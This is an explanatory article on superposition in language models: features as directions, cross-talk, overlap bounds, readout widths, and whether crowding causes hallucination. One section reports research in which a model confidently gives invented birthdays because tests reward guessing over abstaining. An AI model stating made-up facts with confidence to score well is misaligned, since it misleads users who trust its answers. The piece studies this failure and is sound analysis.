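# Why representing more features costs a neural network more, and whether the resulting overlap causes hallucination

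## What features, superposition and hallucination are

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. It has a stack of layers, and each layer turns its input into a list of numbers called the activation vector. The length of that list is the layer's width, m. Models represent far more people, places, languages and ideas than any layer has numbers. The leading explanation for how they all fit is superposition, in which the network represents many properties along overlapping directions in the same space. Because the directions overlap, reading one property picks up traces of others. Some researchers suspect that this interference causes hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes with confidence. People often use these terms loosely, so testing that suspicion requires defining them carefully.

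### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "is written in French". This definition is imprecise. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a report from the AI company Anthropic on which most later work builds, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three versions. A feature could be any function of the input, any property that humans understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a whole neuron (a neuron is one unit of a layer, and its activation is one entry in the vector). They had the last version in mind and admitted that it is slightly circular. Whether a network has more features than dimensions depends on what counts as one feature.

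Most of the field also assumes the linear representation hypothesis: each feature has its own direction in the m-dimensional space, and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. In symbols,

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

where h is the activation vector, d is the number of features the layer represents, w_i is the direction of feature i, and f_i is its value, which is zero when the feature is absent. On any one input only k of the d values differ from zero. When k is much smaller than d, so that each feature is absent most of the time, the features are sparse.

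The hypothesis could be false, and networks can store some things in other ways. The main argument for it, which Elhage and colleagues make, is that a neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can detect a property that lies along a direction in a single step. Experimental evidence also supports it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a case in which Anthropic's researchers forced one direction inside Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its usual maximum. The model then answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge when asked about its physical form.

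A later layer or a researcher recovers a feature's value with a readout. The simplest readout is a dot product, which multiplies the activation vector by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results. If all the directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, the dot product recovers every value exactly. But a space of m dimensions has room for only m such directions.

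Suppose a layer has two dimensions and three features. "Is about Paris" has the direction (1, 0), "is written in French" has (0.6, 0.8), and "mentions a museum" has (0.8, −0.6). All three directions have length one.

| Features present | Activation vector | Paris readout | French readout | Museum readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| French | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
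| Museum | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| French and museum | (1.4, 0.2) | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |

A French text that has nothing to do with Paris still gives a Paris readout of 0.6. This is called interference, or cross-talk. The interference is larger in the last row, where a French article about a museum in Lyon gives a readout of 1.4 for Paris, which is absent, and only 1 for each of the two features that are present.

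A cleverer readout helps only so far. The vector used for reading, v_i, need not equal the feature's own direction, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split any linear readout (leaving out noise) into two parts:

$$v_i \cdot h = (v_i \cdot w_i)\, f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j$$

The first part is the signal and the sum is the cross-talk. If the layer held only Paris and French, reading Paris with (1, −0.75) would remove the cross-talk, since a French text gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and a text about Paris still gives 1. With museum added, the reading vector would have to be perpendicular to both the French and museum directions. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and it also gives 0 for Paris. This cross-talk comes from having three features in two dimensions, and no linear readout can remove it for all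 three.

### What makes it superposition

Overlap alone does not amount to superposition. Anyone can throw a thousand random arrows into a plane, and nobody could then read a thousand values back out. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, therefore set two conditions for a group of features. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the group, meaning that their dot product is not zero. And there must be one decoder, a rule for turning activation vectors back into feature values, that recovers every feature in the group to within a chosen tolerance ε. They score recovery by

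$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error on } f_i}{\text{variance of } f_i}$$

and require at least 1 − ε. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the feature's average value. Strictly, a group no larger than m can meet both conditions if its directions happen to overlap. The case that interests researchers is the one in which the features outnumber the dimensions, because then some overlap is unavoidable.

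Whether the values can be recovered depends on how often features occur together and on the type of decoder. Shi and colleagues' smallest example stores two features in one dimension. Each feature is present (1) with probability p, independently of the other, and otherwise absent (0). The layer stores the single number h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder computes the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), where ReLU is a standard neural network function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This recovers both values exactly unless both features are present. In that case they cancel, h is zero, and the decoder outputs zero for both, as if they were absent.

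The score is 1 − p/(1 − p). If each feature appears on one input in a hundred, that is about 0.99. At one in ten it is 0.89, and at one in two it is zero. The best purely linear readout scores 0.5 however rare the features are, so representing the extra feature well here takes both sparsity and the nonlinear step. A similar step partly fixes the Paris example. Subtracting 0.8 from the Paris readout and setting negative results to zero removes the false alarms whenever a single feature is present, though it also shrinks the true Paris signal to 0.2. The museum in Lyon still causes a false alarm of 0.6.

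A poor score from a linear readout doesn't show that a feature is missing, because a nonlinear decoder might read it well.

### Polysemantic neurons do not prove it

Much of the interest in superposition began with the puzzle of why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Superposition would explain this, because a layer with more features than neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each feature. But a polysemantic neuron does not necessarily mean that the layer has more features than neurons.

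A neuron can respond to several features even when there is no superposition. Suppose two features lie along the axes of a plane, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees moves them to roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features and would look polysemantic if examined alone. But the directions are still at right angles, so their dot product is still zero and the features can be read out as accurately as before. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that a test for superposition has to examine the directions of features, because the behaviour of neurons depends on the coordinate system.

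Neurons can also respond to more than one feature because the computation requires it. For example, a network can multiply two inputs x and y by squaring x + y and x − y, subtracting the second square from the first, and dividing by four. The neurons that compute the squares would respond to both inputs even if the network had enough neurons to represent x and y separately.

The idea of superposition is older than its name. It draws on sparse coding and compressed sensing, which concern how to recover a mostly-zero signal from few measurements, and on distributed representations in neuroscience, where many cells jointly encode each item. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and gave what they believed was the first unambiguous demonstration of superposition in neural networks, but warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Superposition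 in large language models is still a hypothesis. Beckmann and Queloz call it a useful working hypothesis that may turn out false, and compare it to the caloric theory of heat.

### Three sources of a confident falsehood

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) uses "hallucination" for plausible falsehoods that a model produces with too much confidence. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

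That is a closed-book hallucination, a false factual statement that a model gives from its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) with no document to consult. Researchers also use "hallucination" more broadly to include answers that contradict the user's prompt, such as a wrong count of the letters in a word the user typed. Crowded memory for facts is not an obvious explanation for those errors.

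The model may give the wrong birthday because the date never appeared in its training data (missing coverage), in which case a wider layer would not help. Or it may have stored the date too imprecisely to recover it (lossy recall). In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) compare the first to a record missing from a database and the second to a record stored in a damaged, compressed form. Their theory shows that limited memory can force errors even on facts in the training data.

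Their result is about bits of memory, not the angles between directions. Evidence of lossy recall can therefore show that a model had too little room for its facts without showing that overlapping directions caused the errors. It is easy to confuse the claim that limited memory causes factual errors with the claim that overlap does, and much of the evidence people cite for overlap concerns only memory.

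Neither missing coverage nor lossy recall explains why DeepSeek-V3 gave a date instead of abstaining, or declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to incentives. Most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining. Developers who tune models to score well on such tests therefore end up with models that guess. This explanation complements the other two, because a model that lacks the answer and has learned to guess will usually say something false.

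The wrong date looks the same whichever gap caused it, so researchers have tried to sort errors by asking for one fact in several ways. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could produce it when given the text that originally preceded it, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of them with the fact reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without extra reasoning before answering, they failed the stricter test on roughly a quarter to a third of them.

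*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It uses "confabulations" for errors that persist no matter what one changes at the time of asking, and "semantic illusions" for errors on facts that the same model gets right when asked in another form, or even when asked the same way again.

These results weaken the simple explanation that hallucination comes from overfull memory, at least for facts prominent enough to be on Wikipedia, because many of the failures concern facts that the model can produce under some other prompt. They don't rule out interference, which depends on which other features are present and so could in principle disrupt the readout of a fact in some contexts but not others. The categories also don't isolate lossy recall, because the confabulations and the facts that Calderon and colleagues count as not encoded both include facts absent from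 training as well as facts learned too weakly. Telling these apart requires an experiment in which the researcher controls what the model was trained on.

### What a crowding account has to establish

The proposal that overlap between feature directions causes some closed-book hallucinations can go by the name of the crowding account. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) makes a closely related proposal: superposition loses information, and one can predict some of a language model's mistakes from how strongly the active features interfere. The mistakes in question arise when a model combines several concepts, which is not the same as getting a birthday wrong. To reach the birthday, the account has to establish four things:

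1. The model's features outnumber the dimensions of the layer that holds them.
2. The overlap that follows corrupts the readout of a feature.
3. The corrupted readout selects a wrong fact.
4. The model states that fact instead of abstaining.

If the linear representation hypothesis holds and a layer has more than m features, it follows from geometry that some of their directions overlap. The number of features is uncertain. Researchers estimate it with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as sparse sums of learned directions, but they still disagree about whether those directions are the model's own features.

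It is less certain that overlap does harm. Sparse features are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinear step can filter out small amounts of interference. Interference can even help. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of which common words occur in passages of Wikipedia text. The networks gave related words similar directions, so the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". Interference may also help in the Paris example. French texts about museums are often about Paris, so a high Paris readout would usually be right, though it would be wrong for the museum in Lyon. That error would be plausible, and a theory of hallucination needs to explain plausible errors. But this is conjecture, because the networks were trained to reconstruct word lists and were not tested on factual questions.

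The leak also has to change the answer. A model picks among candidates, so a leak changes the answer only if it lifts a wrong candidate above the right one. In the table, French on its own leaks 0.6 into Paris but still comes out ahead with 1. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on made-up facts. They found that the vector for each subject was roughly a sum of the vectors for its attributes, and that a later part of the network picked out the attribute needed to answer the question. They also proved that such a network can recall every fact correctly with a width that grows only with the logarithm of the number of subjects. Heavy sharing of dimensions is thus compatible with perfect recall. To show that overlap makes a model pick wrong facts, an experiment would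 ideally change the overlap while holding the amount of memory fixed, which is hard to do in a large model.

The case for the last step is fairly strong, but it has little to do with crowding. The argument from test incentives applies to any model that developers tune against such tests, and Kalai and colleagues note that their analysis does not rely on the transformer architecture. A model with no interference could still make up a birthday that was missing from its training data, and badly corrupted readouts need not prevent a model from answering "I don't know".

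## How overlap between features grows with their number

When a layer has no free dimension for a new feature, it can either leave the feature out or give it a direction that overlaps with those of other features. Leaving it out causes an error whenever the feature is present, while overlap causes an error whenever cross-talk produces a wrong readout. In small cases, the error from each option is easy to calculate exactly.

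### Two features in one dimension, three in two

In the earlier example, two features share one dimension, and each is present with probability p, independently of the other. If the layer stores only the first feature, a decoder that always outputs 0 for the second has a squared error of 1 whenever the second is present, so its average squared error is p.

If the layer instead stores both features as h = f₁ − f₂, the ReLU decoder makes an error only when both are present, which happens with probability p². It then outputs 0 for both, an error of 1 on each, so the average total error is 2p².

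Sharing reduces the error when 2p² is less than p, which is true when p, the probability that a feature is present, is below one half. It cuts the error from 0.1 to 0.02 for features present on one input in ten, and from 0.01 to 0.0002 for features present on one in a hundred.

This comparison slightly overstates the error from dropping a feature, because it assumes the decoder guesses zero for that feature. Shi and colleagues note that guessing the average value, p, lowers the error to p(1 − p), and sharing with the plain ReLU then has the lower error only when p is below one third. But the shared version can also guess better when h is zero, and if both decoders make their best guess, sharing has the lower error at every p except one half, where they tie. For rare features these refinements hardly matter, because the error from dropping shrinks in proportion to p and the error from sharing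 in proportion to p².

A network can represent three features in two dimensions by giving them directions 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5. The table shows the three readouts when each feature present has the value 1.

| Features present | Readouts before the ReLU | Readouts after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
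| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The decoder recovers a single feature exactly, whatever its strength. When two are present, it identifies the right ones but recovers them at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, the same as for an input with no features, so no decoder can distinguish the two inputs. But if each feature appears independently in one input in a hundred, all three appear together in only one in a million.

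Both examples rely on negative overlaps, which let the ReLU remove all the cross-talk from a single active feature. This works for at most 2m features in m dimensions, because no larger set of directions can avoid having a positive dot product between some pair (a standard result in geometry). Five features in a plane, for instance, can form a pentagon, but neighbours then overlap by about +0.31. A ReLU lets that overlap through unless the decoder subtracts a threshold first, as in the Paris example.

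### A lower bound on the total overlap

For larger numbers of features it helps to have a measure of crowding that doesn't depend on a particular arrangement. Suppose that every feature direction has length one and that the network reads each feature along its own direction. The cross-talk in the readout of feature i is then the sum of (w_i · w_j) f_j over all the other features j. If the values are uncorrelated and each varies around zero with the same variance σ², the average squared error, added up over all features, is σ² times the total squared overlap:

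$$T = \sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

The sum counts each pair twice, because feature i disturbs the readout of feature j and feature j disturbs the readout of feature i.

Shi and colleagues give a short proof that T can't fall below a certain value when d is larger than m. Write all the dot products into a table with d rows and d columns, called the Gram matrix. Every entry on its diagonal is 1, because each direction has length one. The eigenvalues of this matrix (the factors by which it stretches space along its principal axes) therefore add up to d. At most m of them differ from zero, because the directions all lie in m dimensions. The squares of all the entries in the matrix add up to the same number as the squares of the eigenvalues. When m numbers have a fixed sum d, their squares add up to the least when the numbers are all equal, at d/m each. So the squared entries add up to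 at least m(d/m)², which is d²/m. The diagonal accounts for d of that, and the rest is overlap:

$$T \geq \frac{d^2}{m} - d = \frac{d(d-m)}{m}$$

The three directions at 120 degrees reach this minimum. Each of their six ordered pairs has a squared overlap of 0.25, for a total of 1.5, which matches the formula's 3 × 1/2. The pentagon also reaches it, with a total of 7.5. In general, a set of directions reaches the minimum when it spreads evenly over the m dimensions.

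Dividing the minimum by the d(d − 1) ordered pairs gives the smallest possible average squared overlap. The largest overlap can't be smaller than the average, so at least one pair must satisfy

$$|w_i \cdot w_j| \geq \sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}$$

This is the Welch bound, which dates from 1974. The table applies both bounds to a layer with 100 dimensions.

| Features (d) | Minimum total squared overlap | Minimum per feature | Increase in the minimum for one more feature | Welch bound on the largest overlap |
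|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.01 | 0 |
| 200 | 200 | 1 | 3.01 | 0.071 |
| 400 | 1,200 | 3 | 7.01 | 0.087 |
| 800 | 5,600 | 7 | 15.01 | 0.094 |

Going from d to d + 1 features raises the minimum total overlap by (2d + 1 − m)/m. With m = 100, the 101st feature adds about 1 and the 801st adds about 15. Each new feature adds more than the last because there are more existing features for its direction to overlap with.

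These increases assume that all the existing directions can shift to make room. If they stay fixed, adding one direction to an evenly spread set increases the total overlap by 2d/m, which is 2 instead of 1.01 for the 101st feature and 16 instead of 15.01 for the 801st.

The bound on the largest overlap, in the last column, barely rises between 200 and 800 features, and it never exceeds 1/√m, which is 0.1 here. So the total overlap can grow without any two features moving much closer together. Its growth comes mostly from the number of pairs, which rises with the square of d.

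### What the bound does not imply

For several reasons, this table doesn't imply that a network with eight times as many features as dimensions must misread them badly.

The rising error per added feature depends on reading each feature at full strength along its own direction. Shi and colleagues also derive the minimum error across all possible linear readouts, under the same assumptions about the feature values. For d features in m dimensions, it is (d − m)σ². With 800 features in 100 dimensions, that is 700σ² instead of 5,600σ², and each extra feature adds σ², however many there are already.

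When the directions spread evenly, the best readout keeps the same reading directions and multiplies every result by m/d, which is one eighth here. This shrinks the true signal as much as the cross-talk, so it doesn't help a later layer decide whether a feature is present. The resulting error, d − m, is the same as the layer would get by storing m features at right angles and dropping the rest. So for features that vary in this uniform way, superposition with a linear readout has no advantage in average squared error. Its advantage in the small examples came from sparsity together with the ReLU.

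Feature directions can also overlap heavily with little cross-talk. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, construct a layer in which all the feature directions point almost the same way and linear readouts still recover every value accurately. They add one shared vector to every feature direction, and a different shared vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every reading vector. This works because cross-talk depends only on the dot product between one feature's reading vector and another feature's direction. The construction needs long vectors, because if the reading vectors and feature directions all have a length close to one, the readouts can only be accurate if the feature directions are nearly perpendicular. Still, large overlaps between feature directions in a trained model are not enough to show that the features interfere.

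The most important reason is sparsity. The bound sums the error over all d readouts and treats every feature as equally variable, but on any one input only the k active features produce cross-talk.

### How many features are active matters more than how many are stored

If the feature directions are random unit vectors in m dimensions, the dot product of any two has mean zero and variance 1/m. When k features are active, each with the value 1, they all interfere with the readout of an absent feature, and the variances of their contributions add up to about k/m. For a feature that is present, the variance of the interference is (k − 1)/m, because the feature doesn't interfere with itself. Neither variance depends on d, the number of stored features.

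This is consistent with the overlap bound. When d is much larger than m, the minimum overlap per feature is close to d/m. But a feature active on only a small fraction k/d of inputs has a variance of about k/d, and multiplying the two gives k/m, which does not depend on d. Extra features add overlap, but they disturb the readout of another feature only when they are active.

Storing more features leads to more false activations, because each absent feature can be mistaken for a present one. In a layer with m = 1,000 and k = 20, the cross-talk has variance 0.02, so its standard deviation is about 0.14. If a later layer counts a feature as present when its readout exceeds 0.5, halfway between absent and present, the threshold is about 3.5 standard deviations above zero. Normally distributed cross-talk would exceed it with a probability of about 0.0002. That gives about 2 false activations per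 input with 10,000 stored features, and about 200 with a million.

Missed features are much rarer. A feature that is present is missed only if cross-talk of −0.5 or lower pulls its reading below 0.5, and only the 20 features present in an input can be missed. This happens on roughly one input in 350, however many features the layer stores. Nearly all the errors in this setting are absent features read as present.

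A typical leak from one active feature is about 0.03, far below the threshold, so a false activation occurs only if many of the 20 leaks happen to have the same sign.

The normal approximation seems good. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, compared it with simulations of random directions with up to 4,096 features, 64 to 512 dimensions and 2 to 24 active features, running 40,000 trials for each combination of settings. The observed failure rate converged on the predicted one as failures became rare. However, the example above is larger than any of these simulations, and the directions in a trained network aren't necessarily random.

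A network needs about 70% more dimensions to offset the extra false activations from having a hundred times as many features. To bring the number of false activations among a million features back down to 2, the threshold has to be about 4.6 standard deviations above zero instead of 3.5, which requires a width of about 1,700.

So far, k has been fixed at 20 while d grew. Suppose instead that every feature has the same probability p of being active. Then the average number of active features is pd, the variance of the cross-talk is about pd/m, and each added feature makes every readout noisier. The next table gives false activations per input for m = 1,000, both with k fixed at 20 and with p fixed at 0.002, where the input has the average number of active features, pd.

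| Features stored | False activations if k stays at 20 | Active features if p stays at 0.002 | False activations if p stays at 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 200 | 13,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 360,000 |

In the bottom right corner the typical cross-talk is larger than the signal, and the readouts are close to useless.

Real language models probably fall somewhere between these cases. A sentence about Lyon mentions the same number of things however many features the model represents, which suggests that k grows slowly. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) discusses a hypothesis that larger models add increasingly rare features. Suppose the hundredth most common feature appears a hundredth as often as the most common one, the thousandth a thousandth as often, and so on. Then going from 10,000 features to a million raises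 the average number active by only about half. But nobody has a reliable count of k in a large model, because it depends on what counts as a feature.

How k grows with d matters for the crowding account. If k stays nearly constant, learning more facts adds false activations slowly, and a little extra width removes them. If k grows in proportion to d, the same layer soon becomes unreadable.

### Alternating and simultaneous interference

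Rarity also changes which kind of interference occurs. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between features with overlapping directions. In alternating interference, only one feature is present, and the network has to avoid reading the other as well. In simultaneous interference, both features are present, and the network has to recognise both instead of, say, reading one at double strength.

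If two features each appear independently with probability p, exactly one is present with probability 2p(1 − p), or about 2p for rare features, and both are present with probability p². At p = 0.01, alternating interference has about 200 times as many chances to occur as simultaneous interference.

Alternating interference is also easier to filter out, because a threshold can separate a strong readout from a weak one. When both features can be present at once, the network also has to treat a medium readout and a strong one as the same fact. In the earlier Paris example, the Paris readout is 0.6 for a French text about something else, 1 for an English text about Paris, and 1.6 for a French text about Paris. Subtracting 0.6 and clipping negative values to zero removes the false readout, but the two texts about Paris still give different readouts, 0.4 and 1.0.

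As features get rarer, the benefit of storing each one and the error from alternating interference both fall in proportion to p, so the balance between them stays about the same. The error from simultaneous interference falls in proportion to p², so it soon becomes negligible next to the benefit. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that whether superposition is worthwhile depends mostly on simultaneous interference. The example of two features in one dimension fits this, since the ReLU removes alternating interference completely and the whole error of 2p² comes from inputs with both features.

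Features that can never occur together can't interfere with each other by being active at the same time. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of pairs of consecutive words. A text can't have "social security" and "prime factors" ending at the same word, so a network can give such pairs heavily overlapping directions with little loss in performance. This argument doesn't apply to correlated features, and it doesn't establish which arrangement a network learns in training.

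The type of value a feature takes matters as well. If a feature is either present or absent, a threshold between 0 and 1 can separate its true value from small amounts of interference. This doesn't work for a continuous feature, such as the height of an object, because a small true value looks the same as interference from a large value of another feature. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that some yes-or-no properties behave like continuous ones inside a model. For example, whether a text is in French may depend on many small clues, and the network may represent something closer to a probability.

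### How wide a layer has to be

Researchers have given quite different answers about how many dimensions d features need, but the answers are compatible because they concern different tasks. The widths below hold up to a constant factor unless a specific number is given.

The easiest task is to find d directions that are all nearly perpendicular, meaning that every pair overlaps by less than some tolerance μ. Random directions achieve this in about (log d)/μ² dimensions, so the number of directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. According to the formula in the proof by Garg and colleagues, with μ = 0.2 and a 99% chance of success, 1,000 dimensions are enough for about 2,000 random directions, and 2,000 dimensions are enough for about 48 million.

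Elhage and colleagues cited this property of high-dimensional spaces as one reason superposition is plausible. But the property only limits the overlap between pairs of features, and small overlaps can add up. If 20 features are active and each adds 0.2 to the same readout, the total interference is 4, four times a signal of 1.

A smaller tolerance for overlap can rule that out. Suppose one linear readout has to recover every feature to within an error ε, on every possible input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. If each pair overlaps by less than ε/k, then even k leaks that all point the same way add up to less than ε. Substituting μ = ε/k into the formula for the width needed for nearly perpendicular directions gives (k² log d)/ε². Covering the worst case therefore makes the width grow with the square of k.

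Garg and colleagues prove that no cleverer design does much better. For a fixed ε, and with k small compared with d, any layer with this guarantee needs a width of at least about (k²/log k) log(d/k). Their argument finds an input that breaks any layer that is too narrow:

1. Put the responses of every readout to every feature into a square table. Its rank (the number of independent rows) is at most m, and its diagonal entries are close to 1. A known theorem implies that a table like this has a large entry off the diagonal if m is too small.
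2. The same holds for every large enough subset of the features, so interfering pairs occur throughout the table.
3. A theorem about networks of connected points, due to Turán, then implies that some single readout picks up at least 2k other features, each with a leak of more than ε/k.
4. At least k of those leaks have the same sign. An input with exactly those k features active pushes the readout off by more than ε.

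Choosing the reading vectors freely doesn't remove the square, because the proof already allows them to differ from the feature directions. A simple nonlinear step doesn't remove it either. Garg and colleagues show that for features that are either present or absent, adding a threshold and a ReLU to each readout leaves the required width essentially unchanged. The ReLU was essential in the two-feature example because it improved the recovered values. It wasn't needed to identify the feature when only one was active, since the sign of h already did that.

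An input that lines up k leaks against one readout may almost never occur. Vompa therefore asks for less. Fix any set of k active features in advance, then draw all the directions at random, independently of the feature values. A width of about k log d is now enough for one linear readout to recover every value to within a fixed error, with high probability. With no other source of noise, the guarantee holds at a width of

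$$m \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

where δ is the allowed chance of failure. For k = 20, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this is about 2,300 dimensions for 10,000 features and about 3,100 for a million. Garg and colleagues' construction for the worst case, with the same tolerance and the same 1% chance that the random draw fails, uses about 103,000 dimensions for a million features. None of these numbers is the smallest possible width, but they show how much it costs to cover every combination.

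There are more than 10¹⁰¹ ways to choose 20 features from a million, so even if a layer fails on only 1% of combinations, it can misread an enormous number of them. Such a network would still read most inputs correctly. That would fit the crowding account, since models often get a fact right under one wording of a question and wrong under another. This is only a possibility, because Vompa's theorem assumes random directions, and he describes its connection to how language models work as speculative.

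A classical result from compressed sensing shows that a nonlinear decoder can provide the worst-case guarantee with a smaller width. The decoder finds the set of feature values that reproduces the activation vector exactly and has the smallest sum of absolute values. With a width of about k log(d/k), it exactly recovers every input with at most k active features.

Decoding requires all the feature directions, and they have to satisfy a condition called restricted isometry, which means roughly that any combination of a few directions has about the length it would have if they were perpendicular. Random directions satisfy this condition with high probability once the layer is wide enough. The three directions at 120 degrees don't satisfy it for inputs with three active features, because their sum has length zero.

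| Task | Width, up to constant factors | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every pair's overlap below μ | (log d)/μ² is enough | None about inputs, and so no guarantee when several features are active |
| Read a fixed set of active features with one linear readout (Vompa) | k log d is enough | Random directions independent of the values; values between −1 and 1; a small chance of failure |
| Read every input with one linear readout (Garg and colleagues) | k² log d is enough, and nearly that much is necessary | At most k active features; values between −1 and 1; a fixed error tolerance; k small compared with d for the lower limit |
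| Recover every input exactly by sparse optimisation | k log(d/k) is enough | At most k active features; known directions with restricted isometry; no noise |

Sparse optimisation usually takes many rounds of calculation, so a single layer can't do it in one step, as it can a dot product. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement step-by-step algorithms of this kind. No one knows whether trained language models do this. If they did, they could pack features more densely than any linear readout can recover, and standard sparse autoencoders, which Vompa argues are subject to the limits of linear readouts, would miss some of those features.

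In every row of the table, the number of stored features enters only through its logarithm, while the number of active features enters directly or as a square. So storing a great many features doesn't, by geometry alone, make a model likely to misread them. An argument that overlap is harmful has to rest on inputs that activate many features at once, on learned directions that are worse than random ones, or on the extra width a network needs to compute new features as well as read stored ones.

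## Why computing with features costs more than storing them

The widths given so far are for layers that keep their features readable and pass them on without computing anything new. Suppose a layer stores the features "is about Paris" and "mentions a museum", each with the value 0 or 1, and a later part of the network depends on whether a text has both properties. The network then has to compute a new feature, the AND of the two, which is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise.

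No linear readout gives this value, even if the two stored features have perpendicular directions and don't interfere at all. A linear readout has the form af₁ + bf₂ + c. For it to give 0 when neither feature is present, c has to be 0. For it to give 0 when only one is present, a and b have to be 0 too, and then it also gives 0 when both are present. The best compromise is off by 1/4 in every case. A single neuron with a ReLU gets every case right:

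$$f_1 \wedge f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2 - 1)$$

But with one neuron per AND, the number of neurons needed grows quickly, since 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs. Gurnee and colleagues therefore distinguish representational superposition, which compresses features so that a later layer can recover them, from computational superposition, in which a layer computes more features than it has neurons. They describe the second as more complex and less well understood.

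### Counting the parameters

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit on how far neurons can share this work. In their setting, a task is an ordered list of d′ pairs of features. The network has to output the AND of the first pair in first place, the AND of the second pair in second place, and so on. One architecture has to be able to perform every such task, with only its parameters changing from task to task. When the network may not make mistakes, the proof is a counting argument:

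1. Take d′ different pairs. There are d′! ways to order them (d′ × (d′ − 1) × … × 1), and each order is a different function.
2. Two different functions need different parameters, because the same architecture with the same parameters always gives the same outputs.
3. B bits of parameters allow only 2ᴮ settings, so B must be at least log₂(d′!), which grows like d′ log d′.
4. A layer that connects m neurons to m others has about m² weights. If the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed, the network holds a constant times m² bits. Its width must therefore be at least of order √(d′ log d′).

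For a million outputs, log₂(d′!) is about 18.5 million bits, so a network with four layers and 8 bits per weight needs at least 760 neurons per layer. For 100 million outputs it needs at least about 8,900, almost twelve times as many. The width needed to store that many yes-or-no features, with a fixed number active, is of order log d′, which rises by only a third over the same range. A layer of width m can therefore store a number of features exponential in m, but an architecture of this kind can compute at most about m²/log m.

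The bound also holds for networks that make some mistakes. Adler and Shavit pick a large set of tasks, any two of which differ on more than twice as many inputs as the network may get wrong, so no single parameter setting can serve for both. Shi and colleagues point out that the error rate here covers only inputs in which the two active features form one of the listed pairs. If it covered all possible pairs, a network that always output 0 could score well. If the network may make some errors and also give its outputs in any order, the proven minimum drops to about d′ bits.

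None of this sets a minimum number of parameters for a single specialised function. An engineer could build any one list of pairs into the architecture, leaving no parameters to set. A function can also have a short description. A few words can specify a million pairs in alphabetical order, but specifying them in a shuffled order takes millions of bits. Nobody knows how much of what a language model computes is like the shuffled list, though arbitrary facts such as birthdays seem closer to it.

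The bound holds for any activation function, even when only two features are active at a time, and whether or not the features overlap. Because the proof doesn't rely on interference, the bound supports the claim that limited memory restricts what a network can do, but not that overlap causes errors.

### Sharing neurons through random connections

Overlap does matter in the designs that come close to this limit. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest one. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features, adds up their values, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it responds when at least two features in its subset are active. A readout finds the AND of a particular pair by averaging the outputs of all the neurons that read both features.

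If a network has 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron reads each feature with a probability of 0.1, about 100 neurons read both "Paris" and "museum". About 10 of those also read "French". The table shows the average over the 100 neurons.

| Active features | Response of the 100 neurons | Readout for "Paris and museum" |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, museum | All give 1 | 1 |
| Paris, museum, French | 90 give 1 and 10 give 2 | 1.1 |
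| Paris, French | 10 give 1 | 0.1 |
| French, politics | 1 gives 1 | 0.01 |

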